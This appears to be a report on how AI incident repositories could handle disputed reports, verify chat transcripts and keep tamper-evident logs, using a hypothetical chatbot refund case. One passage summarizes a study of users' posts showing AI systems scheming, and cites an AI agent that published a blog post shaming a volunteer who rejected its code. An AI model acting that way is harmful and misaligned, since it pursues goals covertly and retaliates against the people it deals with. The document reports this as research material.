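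Disputes rarely show up in the CVE list. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 40,480 records for 2025, of which 1,648 were rejected and 120 (0.3 percent) were marked as disputed. That count leaves out cases where a vendor turns down a report and the reporter gives up, because no record is created. The CVE Board has also debated what to do about records that stay disputed permanently. Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to keep showing readers both sides. For a repository, showing both sides makes sense when the disagreement is about wording, but somebody should try to settle factual questions, such as whether a customer's receipt is genuine.

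The program's governance has weak points. Its board approves the rules, and the people listed in the January minutes include employees of Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, whose products appear in the records. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When a board member asked again to see the contract, MITRE's staff said they couldn't provide it, so the board oversees the program without knowing its funding terms.

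Those terms became a public issue after what DiMolfetta calls a contracting fiasco in 2025, and an amendment planned for the 2027 defense package would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records, but experts were skeptical, partly because the agency hadn't released baseline figures for measuring improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). By November the agency had a new framework for the program, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examined what it would mean for businesses.

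An AI repository could borrow CVE's deadlines, its rule for doubtful cases and its "disputed" tag without letting companies write the first version of entries about themselves. Vendors have a reason to cooperate with CVE that AI companies mostly lack. McGregor points out that people generally see sharing security flaws as good for both companies and the public, whereas a record of harm can help someone sue. A developer that got to rule first on the refund entry would have a strong reason to decide that nothing had happened.

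### Independent hosts in other industries

Other industries have tried giving incident records to an organization with no power over the companies involved. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare, and described the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but the system is run by the space agency NASA, which has no regulatory power over them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

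Wei and Heim argue that a host that isn't a regulator can work better because people trust it more when it can't penalize them, and because it has less reason to discourage reports that would make a regulator look bad. They make a similar point about the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue regulations. Companies take part in its investigations partly to get access to the information.

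But an independent host isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim emphasize that the FAA involved the industry early in designing the aviation system, and that the railroad program never won the same support. They doubt that AI developers would join voluntarily, because developers compete strongly and disclose little about their models.

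The aviation system also protects people who report by hiding who they are and who was involved, which a public AI repository can't do. A repository that names companies is partly meant to hold them accountable, and Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since fear of punishment discourages honest reports. Moving the AI Incident Database to a neutral agency would therefore probably not persuade companies to report their own failures. A neutral host could still hear appeals, lend reviewers to small repositories and keep the list of eligible reviewers, since none of this requires companies to volunteer anything.

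## Provenance: showing where a report came from

Before an appeals body can rule on the refund entry, it has to know whether the customer's transcript is real. Anyone with a basic image editor can add a false policy to a chat screenshot, and the shop can call a real transcript fake. The reviewers need a check that doesn't depend on which side they trust.

### Two meanings of provenance

Archivists and engineers use the word "provenance" for related but different things. InterPARES's *provenance [English]*, a glossary entry from an international project on digital records, defines archival provenance as the relationship between records and the people or organizations that created, accumulated, maintained or used them. A glossary from the Society of American Archivists divides the principle into two rules: keeping records from different origins apart, and keeping them in their creator's order.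 For the refund post, this means saving the whole forum thread in its original order. If the customer admitted further down to shortening the transcript, a moderator who copied only the first post would lose the admission.

In the technical sense, provenance is the history of a file. InterPARES quotes a web standard that defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge how far to trust the data. For the same post, that history might include the address and time of the download, the program that turned the page into plain text, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly.

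A repository needs both kinds of provenance. A single answer cut out of a long conversation can mislead even if its technical history is flawless, because that history began after the context was removed. It is also possible for a complete thread in its original order to contain a forged picture.

### Four questions about one transcript

People who argue about whether a report is "real" may be asking any of four questions:

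| Question | In the refund case | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did this system produce this output? | Did the shop's chatbot write the rule, or did a person? | A record from the server that sent it |
| Has anyone altered the text? | Did the customer cut the words "if the seal is unbroken"? | An untouched original copy |
| Is the account of the event true? | Did the customer buy the goods because of the answer, and did the shop refuse the refund? | The receipt and the shop's emails |
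| Is the case typical? | How often does the chatbot invent this rule? | The shop's logs, or many tests |

Provenance can help show where an output came from and whether it was altered, but it can't show that a customer relied on the answer or that other customers got the same one.

Even unaltered text may not have come from an AI system. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own AI agents for financial gain. People can also mistake an AI for a human, as happened with Cursor's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam".

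Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) faced all four questions at once in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts in which users showed an AI system scheming, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its users or developers didn't want, or doing something related. A language model flagged 183,420 posts from five months as possible reports, and a stronger model and a check for duplicates reduced these to 698 incidents. The researchers list four ways in which a post could mislead them: the screenshot is doctored, the user exaggerates what happened, an ordinary error looks like scheming, or the transcript comes from an experiment. The last three can happen even when the transcript is completely authentic.

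To guard against forgeries, they mainly had the model give lower scores to implausible posts and to types of content that often contain fakes, such as jokes and promotions. This removes clumsy forgeries but may miss careful ones, which are designed to look plausible. The highest-scoring incident had better evidence behind it than its transcript. An AI agent had published a blog post shaming a volunteer who rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used software library. The volunteer wrote an account of the incident, and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, so readers could compare three sources.

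Courts have more ways than a repository to check whether a conversation record is authentic. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VCT* that the plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted complete conversation records as evidence that a chatbot was defective. Showing that such records are authentic still depends on seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody tampered with the company's logs. A repository can't seize a phone or order a company to hand over its logs, so it relies much more on what the submitter saved.

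### What a report needs to carry

Someone who wants to check a report of AI behavior needs seven things:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | An earlier message may have asked the chatbot to make up a policy as a joke |
| Model name and version | Two versions sold under one name can behave differently |
| Date and time | They connect the answer to a version of the model and to the shop's policy on that day |
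| System instructions | This hidden text tells the chatbot its role and rules, and the false rule may be in it |
| Tools and documents | The chatbot may have looked up an outdated policy |
| Settings | Some of them control how much the answers vary |
| Submitter | Their interest may explain why they chose this conversation |

Who is at fault could depend on the system instructions. If the shop had pasted the refund rule into them by mistake, the chatbot would have repeated a false rule instead of inventing one. The title "Invented Refund Rule" would then be wrong, even though the transcript was genuine.

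An ordinary customer can supply the conversation and the date but probably not the rest, since shops rarely say which model they use. Paeth and colleagues point out that information could be missing even if the law required companies to report, because a system's logs may not record enough or somebody may destroy them. A repository could accept incomplete reports, mark each item as known, unknown or withheld, and say who withheld it. Rejecting these reports would favor secretive companies.

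According to Atherton and McGregor, the AI Incident Database's standard submission form has no separate fields for the model version, system instructions or settings. That makes sense for a database built mostly on news articles, since reporters seldom know these details. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers in their guide that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so the same name in 2022 and 2026 may not refer to the same system. A few optional fields for transcript submissions would let moderators record the version while someone still remembers it.

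### Why rerunning the prompt settles little

Asking the chatbot the same question may not settle whether the customer's story is true, because language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

Suppose the chatbot invents the refund rule in 1 percent of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that a run doesn't produce the false rule is 0.99, so a moderator who tries 100 times has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of never seeing it.

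| How often the behavior occurs | Chance that 100 reruns all miss it | Reruns needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of runs | Less than 0.01 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 2,995 |

Rare behavior still matters when many people use a system. If 50,000 customers a month asked about refunds and the system misled 0.1 percent of them, that would be about 50 people a month.

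Failed reruns are some evidence that a report is fake. Suppose a moderator initially thinks the report is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that the chatbot shows the behavior in 1 percent of runs if the report is genuine and never if it is fake. After 100 reruns without the behavior, the chance that the report is genuine falls from 50 to 27 percent. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it falls only to about 48 percent. The moderator doesn't know the rate, so how far to lower the estimate is mostly a guess.

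The chatbot may also have changed since the customer used it. The developer can update the model, and the shop can rewrite the instructions or replace the policy document. A company has the most reason to fix a fault quickly when a complaint about it spreads, so some of the best-known genuine reports may be the hardest to reproduce. Failure to reproduce the behavior is therefore a weak reason to reject a report, but a moderator who works for the developer may find it convenient to stop after ten tries and give that reason.

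A successful rerun shows that the chatbot can produce the false rule, which makes the report more believable. It doesn't confirm the report, because a forger could have run the same test before making the fake.

Reruns are more useful for estimating how common a behavior is now. If the chatbot invents the rule in at least 3 percent of runs, there is less than a 5 percent chance that 100 independent runs would all miss it. A moderator who publishes the number of runs, the dates and the exact prompt gives readers a rough upper limit on the current rate, though not on the rate when the customer asked.

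### Ranking the evidence

The table below goes from weakest to strongest according to how well each form of evidence connects the text to the AI system:

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | Does it connect the text to the system? | Can the company block or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The submitter | No | No |
| Trusted timestamp | A timestamping service | No, only to a date | No |
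| Web archive capture | The archive | Only to a web page | Sometimes, if it runs the page |
| Content credentials | Whoever signed the file | For some images, rarely for chat text | It can decide not to attach them |
| Share link | The AI provider | Yes, while the link works | Yes |
| Proof of what a website sent | A notary | To a server, not to a model | Not once the proof exists |
| Output signed by the provider | The AI provider | Yes | It can decline to sign |

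**Screenshots** are easy to make and nearly as easy to fake, because anyone can use a web browser to change the words on a page before capturing it. They are still useful because they are often the only evidence available. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that screenshots can capture the work of AI agents outside a chat window, where there is no share link.

**A trusted timestamp** shows that a file existed by a certain time. The submitter sends a hash of the file to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. Anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A forger can also timestamp a forgery, but can't backdate it without the service's help. This matters if, for example, a customer claims to have seen an AI's answer before a shop changed its policy. If the customer keeps only a compressed copy of the picture, the timestamp is useless because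 the copy's hash will differ.

**A web archive**, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, stores a dated copy of a public page on its own servers. The copy can prove that the customer's post was on the forum on a certain day, even if a moderator later deletes it, but not that the post was true. Captures often fail on pages that require a login or load their text after the page opens, so the person who requests one should check that the copy includes the post's text. Archives sometimes remove pages when a site's owner asks.

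**Content credentials** are signed statements that software or a camera attaches to a file to record what made it and how it was edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Some image generators attach them to their pictures, which could help identify the tool behind a fake photograph of a politician. Credentials are easily lost, because many websites strip them from uploads and screenshots don't preserve them. They can also mislead while being accurate. If someone photographs a doctored chat on a screen, the credential will correctly record that a camera took the photograph, but it won't show that the chat was doctored.

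### What a share link leaves out

A share link opens a copy of a conversation on the provider's website. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links highly reliable because they "cannot be doctored or faked". Xing and colleagues disagree because the link often shows whatever is currently on the provider's server, which the provider can change.

Shared links are better than screenshots because the person sharing can't simply retype the answer in an image editor. But a genuine link can still mislead. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says a user can share a single response without the rest of the conversation. Someone could ask ChatGPT to write a ridiculous refund policy for a comedy sketch and share only the policy. Viewers also can't see the user's custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. A user could tell the model there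 to state that all opened goods qualify for a refund, then ask an innocent-looking question and share the whole visible conversation. Another OpenAI help page says shared links also omit the list of past chats, files and saved memories that contributed to an answer.

Share links also disappear or change. The creator can update the shared copy, and deleting the conversation or the account removes it. A link made in a company's ChatGPT workspace opens only for members of that workspace and may pick up later messages automatically. OpenAI can revise these rules. It once let people make shared chats visible to search engines but later dropped the option, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reported.

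A company would risk a scandal by altering a shared conversation that embarrassed it, but readers couldn't detect the change from the link alone. A repository should therefore archive the page on the day it receives the link, check that the address belongs to the provider, and timestamp its own copy. These steps are much stronger together than alone, because the provider's address confirms the origin and independent services preserve the text and the date.

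### Proof of what a website sent

A browser's secure connection doesn't prove to anyone else what the chatbot said, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, uses a shared secret key to attach a checksum to each message. The customer can use the checksum to confirm that nobody tampered with the message on the way. But the customer has the same key as the server, so they could write a different answer and compute a valid checksum for it.

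TLSNotary, an open-source project, removes the customer's sole control of the key:

1. The customer's software and a second party, called the notary, set up the connection together. Each holds only a part of the key.
2. They exchange messages with the chatbot's server through a joint calculation that neither could complete alone. The server sees what looks like an ordinary connection.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it. It learns only such things as the time and the length of the messages.
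4. The customer can later reveal the conversation, or parts of it, and anyone who trusts the notary can check those parts against the commitment and the server's certificate.

The method is attractive for a public record mainly because it works without the company's agreement. Grigor and colleagues tested it on commercial AI services without their makers' help. A reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 that normally took 1.8 seconds took about 2.5 seconds with a proof, and 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message of a conversation. When programmers connect directly to such a service, the request can also contain the system instructions, settings and earlier messages, so one proof could cover much of what a checker needs.

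Customers have to plan to use this method, because the software must be running during the conversation. A small request with a 100-kilobyte reply needs about 39 megabytes of uploads, by TLSNotary's estimate. TLSNotary supports only an older version of TLS, and PSE, the Ethereum research group behind the project, marked work on the newer version as paused in its development plan. The plan listed a production-ready release for the second half of 2026. A customer who already had a disputed answer might still be able to reopen the saved chat and prove what the website showed when it was reopened.

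Even a valid proof identifies only the server, not the model. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through another company, RedPill, so their proof could show what RedPill's server sent but not that OpenAI's model wrote it. A proof from the refund shop's website would likewise leave the developer field blank. A dishonest notary could also help the submitter forge a conversation, so a repository shouldn't rely on a notary run by a rival developer.

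The submitter also chooses which proof to show. If a fault occurs in 1 percent of runs, a rival's employee who asks the refund question 299 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and could submit only the bad answer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk that someone could present an old proof as new.

### When the provider signs

A digital signature would be the most direct evidence that a company's system produced a text. The provider would sign each output with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning so that their own services can recognize it when a developer sends it back. It adds that outsiders can't use these signatures to check where a text came from, and that a scheme allowing this would need further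 specification.

Even under a public signing scheme, the company would decide which products' outputs to sign, whether the signature covers the instructions and the model version, and how long to keep the public key available. A company facing lawsuits over what its chatbot said has little reason to give every user a signed copy, though a law could require it to. Once a customer has saved a signed copy, the company would find it harder to take back than a share link.

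Xing and colleagues propose a system in which the user and the provider both sign any part of a conversation that the user shares. That part stays verifiable after the user deletes the original. The system links each question-and-answer pair to the previous pair by a hash, and treats a regenerated answer as a new branch instead of overwriting the old one. In their prototype, the security data added 0.9 percent to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. But the user still chooses which part to share, and the provider would have to adopt the system.

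*Sable* (2026) describes how a server can prove that an output came from a particular set of published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), given the input and the random choices. An auditor could then verify which model produced the output, which a TLSNotary proof can't do. The method wouldn't work for a company that keeps its weights secret, because each proof reveals a little about them. By the paper's estimate, about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all.

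### Keeping the repository's copy faithful

Good evidence can lose its value after it reaches the repository. Atherton and McGregor forbid moderators to reword a source and tell them to check automatically fetched text against the original, record the download date, and never rely on the snippet in a search result. If converting a badly formatted source requires heavy changes, moderators should keep the original file if possible so that another editor can check the conversion.

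It would be safer to keep the original of every transcript. Removing the menus from a saved chat may also remove the model's name, the date or a sign that the user edited a message, a risk that doesn't arise with a newspaper article. A moderator who saves only the clean text could therefore remove details that a later reviewer needs without changing a word of the conversation. The repository could also record the original file and its hash in a log of its moderators' actions.

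The guide advises against screenshots and reposts "with no recoverable provenance", and says that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated something. If a forensic report turns out to be forged, moderators should stop adding material or revise the entry to show the doubt. These rules leave room for judgment, so the moderator should record which form of evidence supports each entry. For example, marking the refund entry "Screenshot only" would give readers more information than adding another "allegedly".

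### Anonymous submitters

Submitters often have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee who reports a fault in their company's chatbot could lose their job, and a customer's transcript may contain an address or a medical complaint. But anonymity also protects a rival company's employee who submits twenty genuine failures of that chatbot and says nothing about the failures of their own company's.

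The AI Incident Database asks submitters for their identity and affiliation but also accepts anonymous reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and user IDs before reviewing posts. Removing these details protects privacy and may keep reviewers from favoring people they know, but it also makes it harder to notice that a single interested party posted several of the reports. The protection is limited because the paper links to the posts it uses as examples.

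They compare their collection to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in the UK can report their own reactions to medicines. Nobody can guarantee that each report is reliable, but many together can still reveal a problem. This is a fair defense of using unverified reports to look for trends, but a weaker defense of publishing an entry that names a company based on one unknown person's report.

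Strong provenance reduces the conflict of interest, because a valid proof of what a server sent is equally good whoever submits it. The submitter's interests then matter less for deciding whether the text is genuine, but they still matter for judging the submitter's account of the context and for checking whether one side is supplying most of the reports.

Detailed evidence can also expose the submitter. ChatGPT's shared conversation links are anonymous by default, but each belongs to an account, so OpenAI could presumably identify who made it. Even without a link, a company that keeps logs could search them for a sentence from the published transcript. A repository that promises anonymity should warn people of this risk before they submit. It could keep the full conversation in restricted storage and publish a shortened version that marks every cut, although readers would then have to trust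 whoever made the cuts.

A repository could tell moderators about a submitter's interests without revealing the submitter's name. A trusted person outside the moderation team would confirm who the submitter is, then give moderators only a general description, such as "works for a competitor", and a pseudonym that stays the same across reports. Moderators could then count how many reports came from the same source. The description has to be broad, because "employee of the shop" identifies someone if the shop has three employees. The trusted person could still leak the name or face a court order to reveal it, so they should delete it once they no longer need it.

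Submitters who won't tell anyone their name should still be able to send reports, labeled to show that nobody has checked whether they have a stake in the matter. Moderators could ask them for stronger evidence of origin, or look for a second source before naming a company. If the anonymous submitter in the refund case works for the chatbot's developer, the moderator employed there especially should not be able to look up the name.

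## Logs that reveal later changes

Suppose the customer in the refund case submits excellent evidence and the repository publishes an entry. A year later, the moderator who works for the developer could delete the report, soften the title or remove the developer's tag. If the repository overwrites old versions, later readers can't tell that anything changed.

A log is tamper-evident if outsiders can detect that someone has altered or deleted part of it. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with an older example, the inventor's lab notebook. Its numbered pages are sewn into the binding and the inventor leaves none blank, so removing or inserting a page leaves marks. Anyone can change a digital file without leaving a mark on the disk, so evidence of tampering has to come from somewhere else.

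Tamper evidence differs from three more familiar safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does | What a dishonest administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper prevention, such as passwords | Keeps out people without permission | Change the record, since administrators have permission |
| Backup | Keeps a copy to restore from | Claim that the backup is the altered copy |
| Ordinary edit history | Lists earlier versions | Alter the history as well as the entry |
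| Tamper-evident log | Lets outsiders detect changes to the past | Change the log, but at the risk of getting caught |

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records in its own custody, so they aim to detect the destruction instead. Recovering the lost text still requires a copy kept elsewhere. They also point out that detection requires someone to check the log. Even a sophisticated log does not protect a repository if nobody examines it.

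### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns a file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however long the file is. Two different files can in principle share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes. Cryptographers call this a collision, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find one.

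A repository can publish a file's hash without publishing the file. If the file is very short, someone might guess the text and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the software should add random characters before hashing the file.

Hash functions can become insecure over time. Haber and Stornetta mentioned one by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest that seemed reasonably secure at the time, but cryptographers later broke Rivest's functions from that period. If a repository's log is meant to last for decades, its operators should therefore rehash the whole log with a newer function before anyone breaks the old one.

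Hashing each file separately doesn't protect the list of files, because an administrator could delete a file together with its hash. Haber and Stornetta solved this with a method now called a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry. Anyone who saved the latest hash will notice the change.

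Haber and Stornetta designed their chain for a timestamping service that its customers might not trust. Each customer received a signed certificate containing a number, the time, the hash of their document and a link to the previous certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into a chain whose later certificates other customers already held. Haber and Stornetta thought the only way left to cheat was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. But *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, by Just, describes a collusion attack on their scheme and warns that a protocol can fail even when its underlying algorithms are secure. This is a reason for a small repository to use established software instead of inventing its own.

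A log's dates also need supporting evidence, because the operator sets the clock. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained how to establish the earliest and latest possible dates for a document. A document that contains something nobody could have predicted, such as a day's closing share prices, can be no older than that day. Using the document to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper, shows that it is no newer than that event. These methods would establish when a repository logged the refund post, but not when the customer talked to the chatbot.

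Hash chains are slow to check because a reader has to follow every link. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, proving that one event was in a log of 80 million took about 800 megabytes of data with a chain and 3 kilobytes with a tree.

### A tree with eight entries

The tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose the refund repository logs its moderators' actions, and the log has eight entries so far:

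| Entry | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | The moderators adopt their inclusion rules |
| 2 | Someone submits an article about a bus crash |
| 3 | A moderator admits the article |
| 4 | Someone submits a court filing |
| 5 | A moderator admits the court filing |
| 6 | The customer submits the refund post |
| 7 | A moderator rejects the post and gives a reason |
| 8 | A moderator merges two tags for the developer |

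The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same for the other pairs, and repeats the process with the results:

```
                  root
            /              \
       h1234                h5678
       /    \               /    \
    h12      h34         h56      h78
    / \      / \         / \      / \
  h1   h2  h3   h4     h5   h6  h7   h8
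```

The hash at the top, the root, depends on all eight entries. If someone changes a word in entry 6, then h6, h56, h5678 and the root all change.

The customer can check that the log includes the refund post without downloading the rest of it. The repository sends three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, and the customer's software does the following:

1. It hashes entry 6, which the customer already has, to get h6.
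2. It combines h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. It combines h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. It combines h1234 and h5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, the post is in the log. The repository would have to find a hash collision to fake this inclusion proof for a post that isn't in the log.

A consistency proof shows whether today's log still contains everything that was in an earlier one. Suppose a journalist saved the root, h1234, when the log had only four entries. The repository now sends one hash, h5678, and the journalist combines it with h1234. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If a moderator had rewritten entry 3, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the repository couldn't find a value that combined with h1234 to give the new root. The proof needs a few more hashes when the earlier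 log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree.

Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ is 8, and a proof for a million needs twenty because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, those twenty hashes take up 640 bytes.

Repositories of AI incidents are far too small to need this efficiency. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it would have needed about a second to log every incident number the AI Incident Database had assigned by mid-November 2026. A plain hash chain would do, because a few thousand actions fit in a file that anyone can download and check from start to finish. Having outsiders save the latest hash matters much more than the log's efficiency.

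Hash trees can also show that search results are complete, which even a small repository might want. Crosby and Wallach describe how to attach labels to entries and have the hashes higher up cover a summary of the labels below. A researcher could then ask for every decision about one developer and verify that the repository hadn't left any out. This only works for decisions that carry the right label, so if a moderator never tagged the developer in a case, the results would pass the check without including it.

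The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that protects connections between browsers and websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check which key belongs to which site. An authority could issue one to an impostor, by mistake or under pressure, and the site's real owner might never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, the authorities submit certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for ones they didn't request. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that these logs use Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe them. The system benefits from having many people with a reason to check the logs, and the developers, shops and customers named in an AI repository would have a similar reason to check its log.

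### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing the customer one that contains the refund post and everyone else one that omits it. Cryptographers call this equivocation. Both logs have valid trees, so the customer gets a correct inclusion proof, while the public gets correct proofs for a log that never contained the post.

A customer who is shown a different version of the log from the public one could expose this by comparing roots with someone who sees the public version, since the same log can't have two different roots at the same length. Crosby and Wallach recommend that users pass roots on to several auditors, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one.

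Passing roots on quickly also protects the record against the customer. Suppose the shop later pays a settlement and the customer agrees to act as if there had never been a complaint. If only the customer had saved the root, the repository could remove the post and nobody else could prove it. An auditor who already has a copy of the root can prove the change without the customer's help.

Outside witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness is an organization that runs a small program and signs the log's current root:

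1. The repository sends the witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and saves it.
3. Readers' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If an honest witness has signed the customer's log, the repository can't give that witness a valid proof for the public log, because neither log extends the other. The witness refuses to sign the public log and now has evidence of the attempt.

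If readers require signatures from t of n witnesses, any two groups of t witnesses share at least 2t − n members. Two conflicting logs can therefore both be accepted only if at least 2t − n witnesses sign both, which an honest witness won't do.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Witnesses who would have to sign both logs | Dishonest witnesses the rule can withstand | Witnesses who can be offline |
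|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A small repository could reasonably start with four witnesses and require signatures from three. Requiring all four to sign protects better against collusion, but it lets any one witness stop the log by refusing to sign.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a forerunner of this idea in 1991. In their other scheme, a document's hash determined which members of a public directory had to sign it, so the author couldn't choose friendly signers. If a tenth of the members were dishonest and the scheme required ten signatures, a forger would need to try about ten billion versions of a document to get ten dishonest signers. If nine-tenths were dishonest, the scheme would need about 219 signatures to make forgery equally hard. An AI repository is unlikely to have a directory that large, but it could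 still let someone else choose its witnesses.

Witnesses don't need to be disinterested, because they only check arithmetic and never decide whether the refund post deserves an entry. This makes them much easier to find than moderators. A developer, its rival and a consumer group could all serve as witnesses, and each would have a reason to report tampering by the others. But a witness would sign the root of a log full of bad decisions as long as nobody had altered them afterward, so its signature isn't evidence that the moderators are fair.

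### What never entered the log

A log can't show that a post is missing if nobody ever entered it. If the developer's employee reads the refund post in an inbox and deletes it without logging it, the log remains consistent and every witness will sign it. An interested moderator would probably prefer this to altering an old entry, because it requires no technical skill and leaves no trace.

Certificate Transparency reduces this problem because the major browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging, which gives certificate authorities a reason to log them. No similar check applies when a moderator fails to log a customer's complaint, so the repository has to give the customer another way to prove the omission.

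A signed receipt at submission can do this if software issues it before any moderator sees the post. In the refund case, it would work like this:

1. The customer uploads the post. The software hashes it and adds the hash to the log as entry 6. Keeping the text itself out of the log also makes personal data easier to erase later.
2. The customer immediately receives a signed receipt with the hash, the time, the version of the inclusion rules then in force and a deadline, say 30 days away.
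3. Before the deadline, the log must show that the moderators published the report, rejected it for a stated reason or extended the deadline.
4. On day 12 a moderator rejects the post because it "does not show that the customer bought anything because of the answer". This becomes entry 7.
5. The customer sends proof of purchase as a new submission and gets another receipt.

The employee now has fewer ways to make the post disappear:

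| What the employee does | What the customer can show |
|---|---|
| Leaves the post in the queue | A receipt with a deadline that has passed, and a log without a decision |
| Rejects it for a poor reason | The reason, its date and the rules in force |
| Replaces the transcript with a milder one | The original file, which matches the hash on the receipt |
| Deletes the submission from the log | A receipt that the current log contradicts |
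| Switches off the receipts | Only that no receipt arrived |

In the last case, the customer at least knows right away that something is wrong and can send the post to another repository. The customer also has to keep the receipt and the original file.

Receipts would also give auditors the rejected submissions they need to compare how moderators treat different companies.

A campaign could flood a repository run by two people with thousands of submissions and then accuse it of missing deadlines. The moderators could answer identical submissions with one logged decision and extend the deadline for the rest, but extending every deadline would in effect abolish deadlines. Someone could also submit a forged transcript and present the receipt as an endorsement, so the receipt should state that nobody has checked whether the submission is authentic.

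Proof of a broken promise has no consequences unless somebody acts on it, so the board or an outside appeals body should review every missed deadline. The software could also list overdue submissions on a public page, leaving out the company's name until a moderator has read the submission.

### A 2026 standard for signed statements

A repository that wanted to build such a system could borrow from a new standard for logs of signed statements. The standard comes from SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF published the design in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a generalization of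 Certificate Transparency. An IETF companion document on how programs should submit statements over the web was still a draft in May.

SCITT is mainly for software. A company signs a statement about a program, such as a list of its components or the result of a security test. A log operator checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone can verify the receipt later without contacting the operator. The example receipt in the standard comes from a tree of eight entries and, like the customer's proof above, contains three hashes.

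An AI repository would gain most from the rules about policies. Birkholz and colleagues require operators to put each registration policy in the log, apply the latest one, and give auditors enough information to repeat the checks. If the refund repository did this, a moderator couldn't tighten the inclusion rules after seeing the customer's post and pretend they had always been that strict. Auditors would find it harder to repeat a judgment about whether a customer relied on a chatbot than a check for a valid signature, so the moderator's reason would still need to mention the facts that decided the case.

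SCITT solves only part of the refund case. A SCITT log issues a receipt only after registering a statement, whereas a Certificate Transparency log can issue a signed promise to add a certificate within a set time. A repository that followed SCITT would therefore have to add its own deadline for the moderators' decision. SCITT logs also accept only statements signed by a recognized party, and an ordinary customer has no such signature. The repository's intake software could instead sign a statement that it received a file with a certain hash, which would let anonymous customers use the system.

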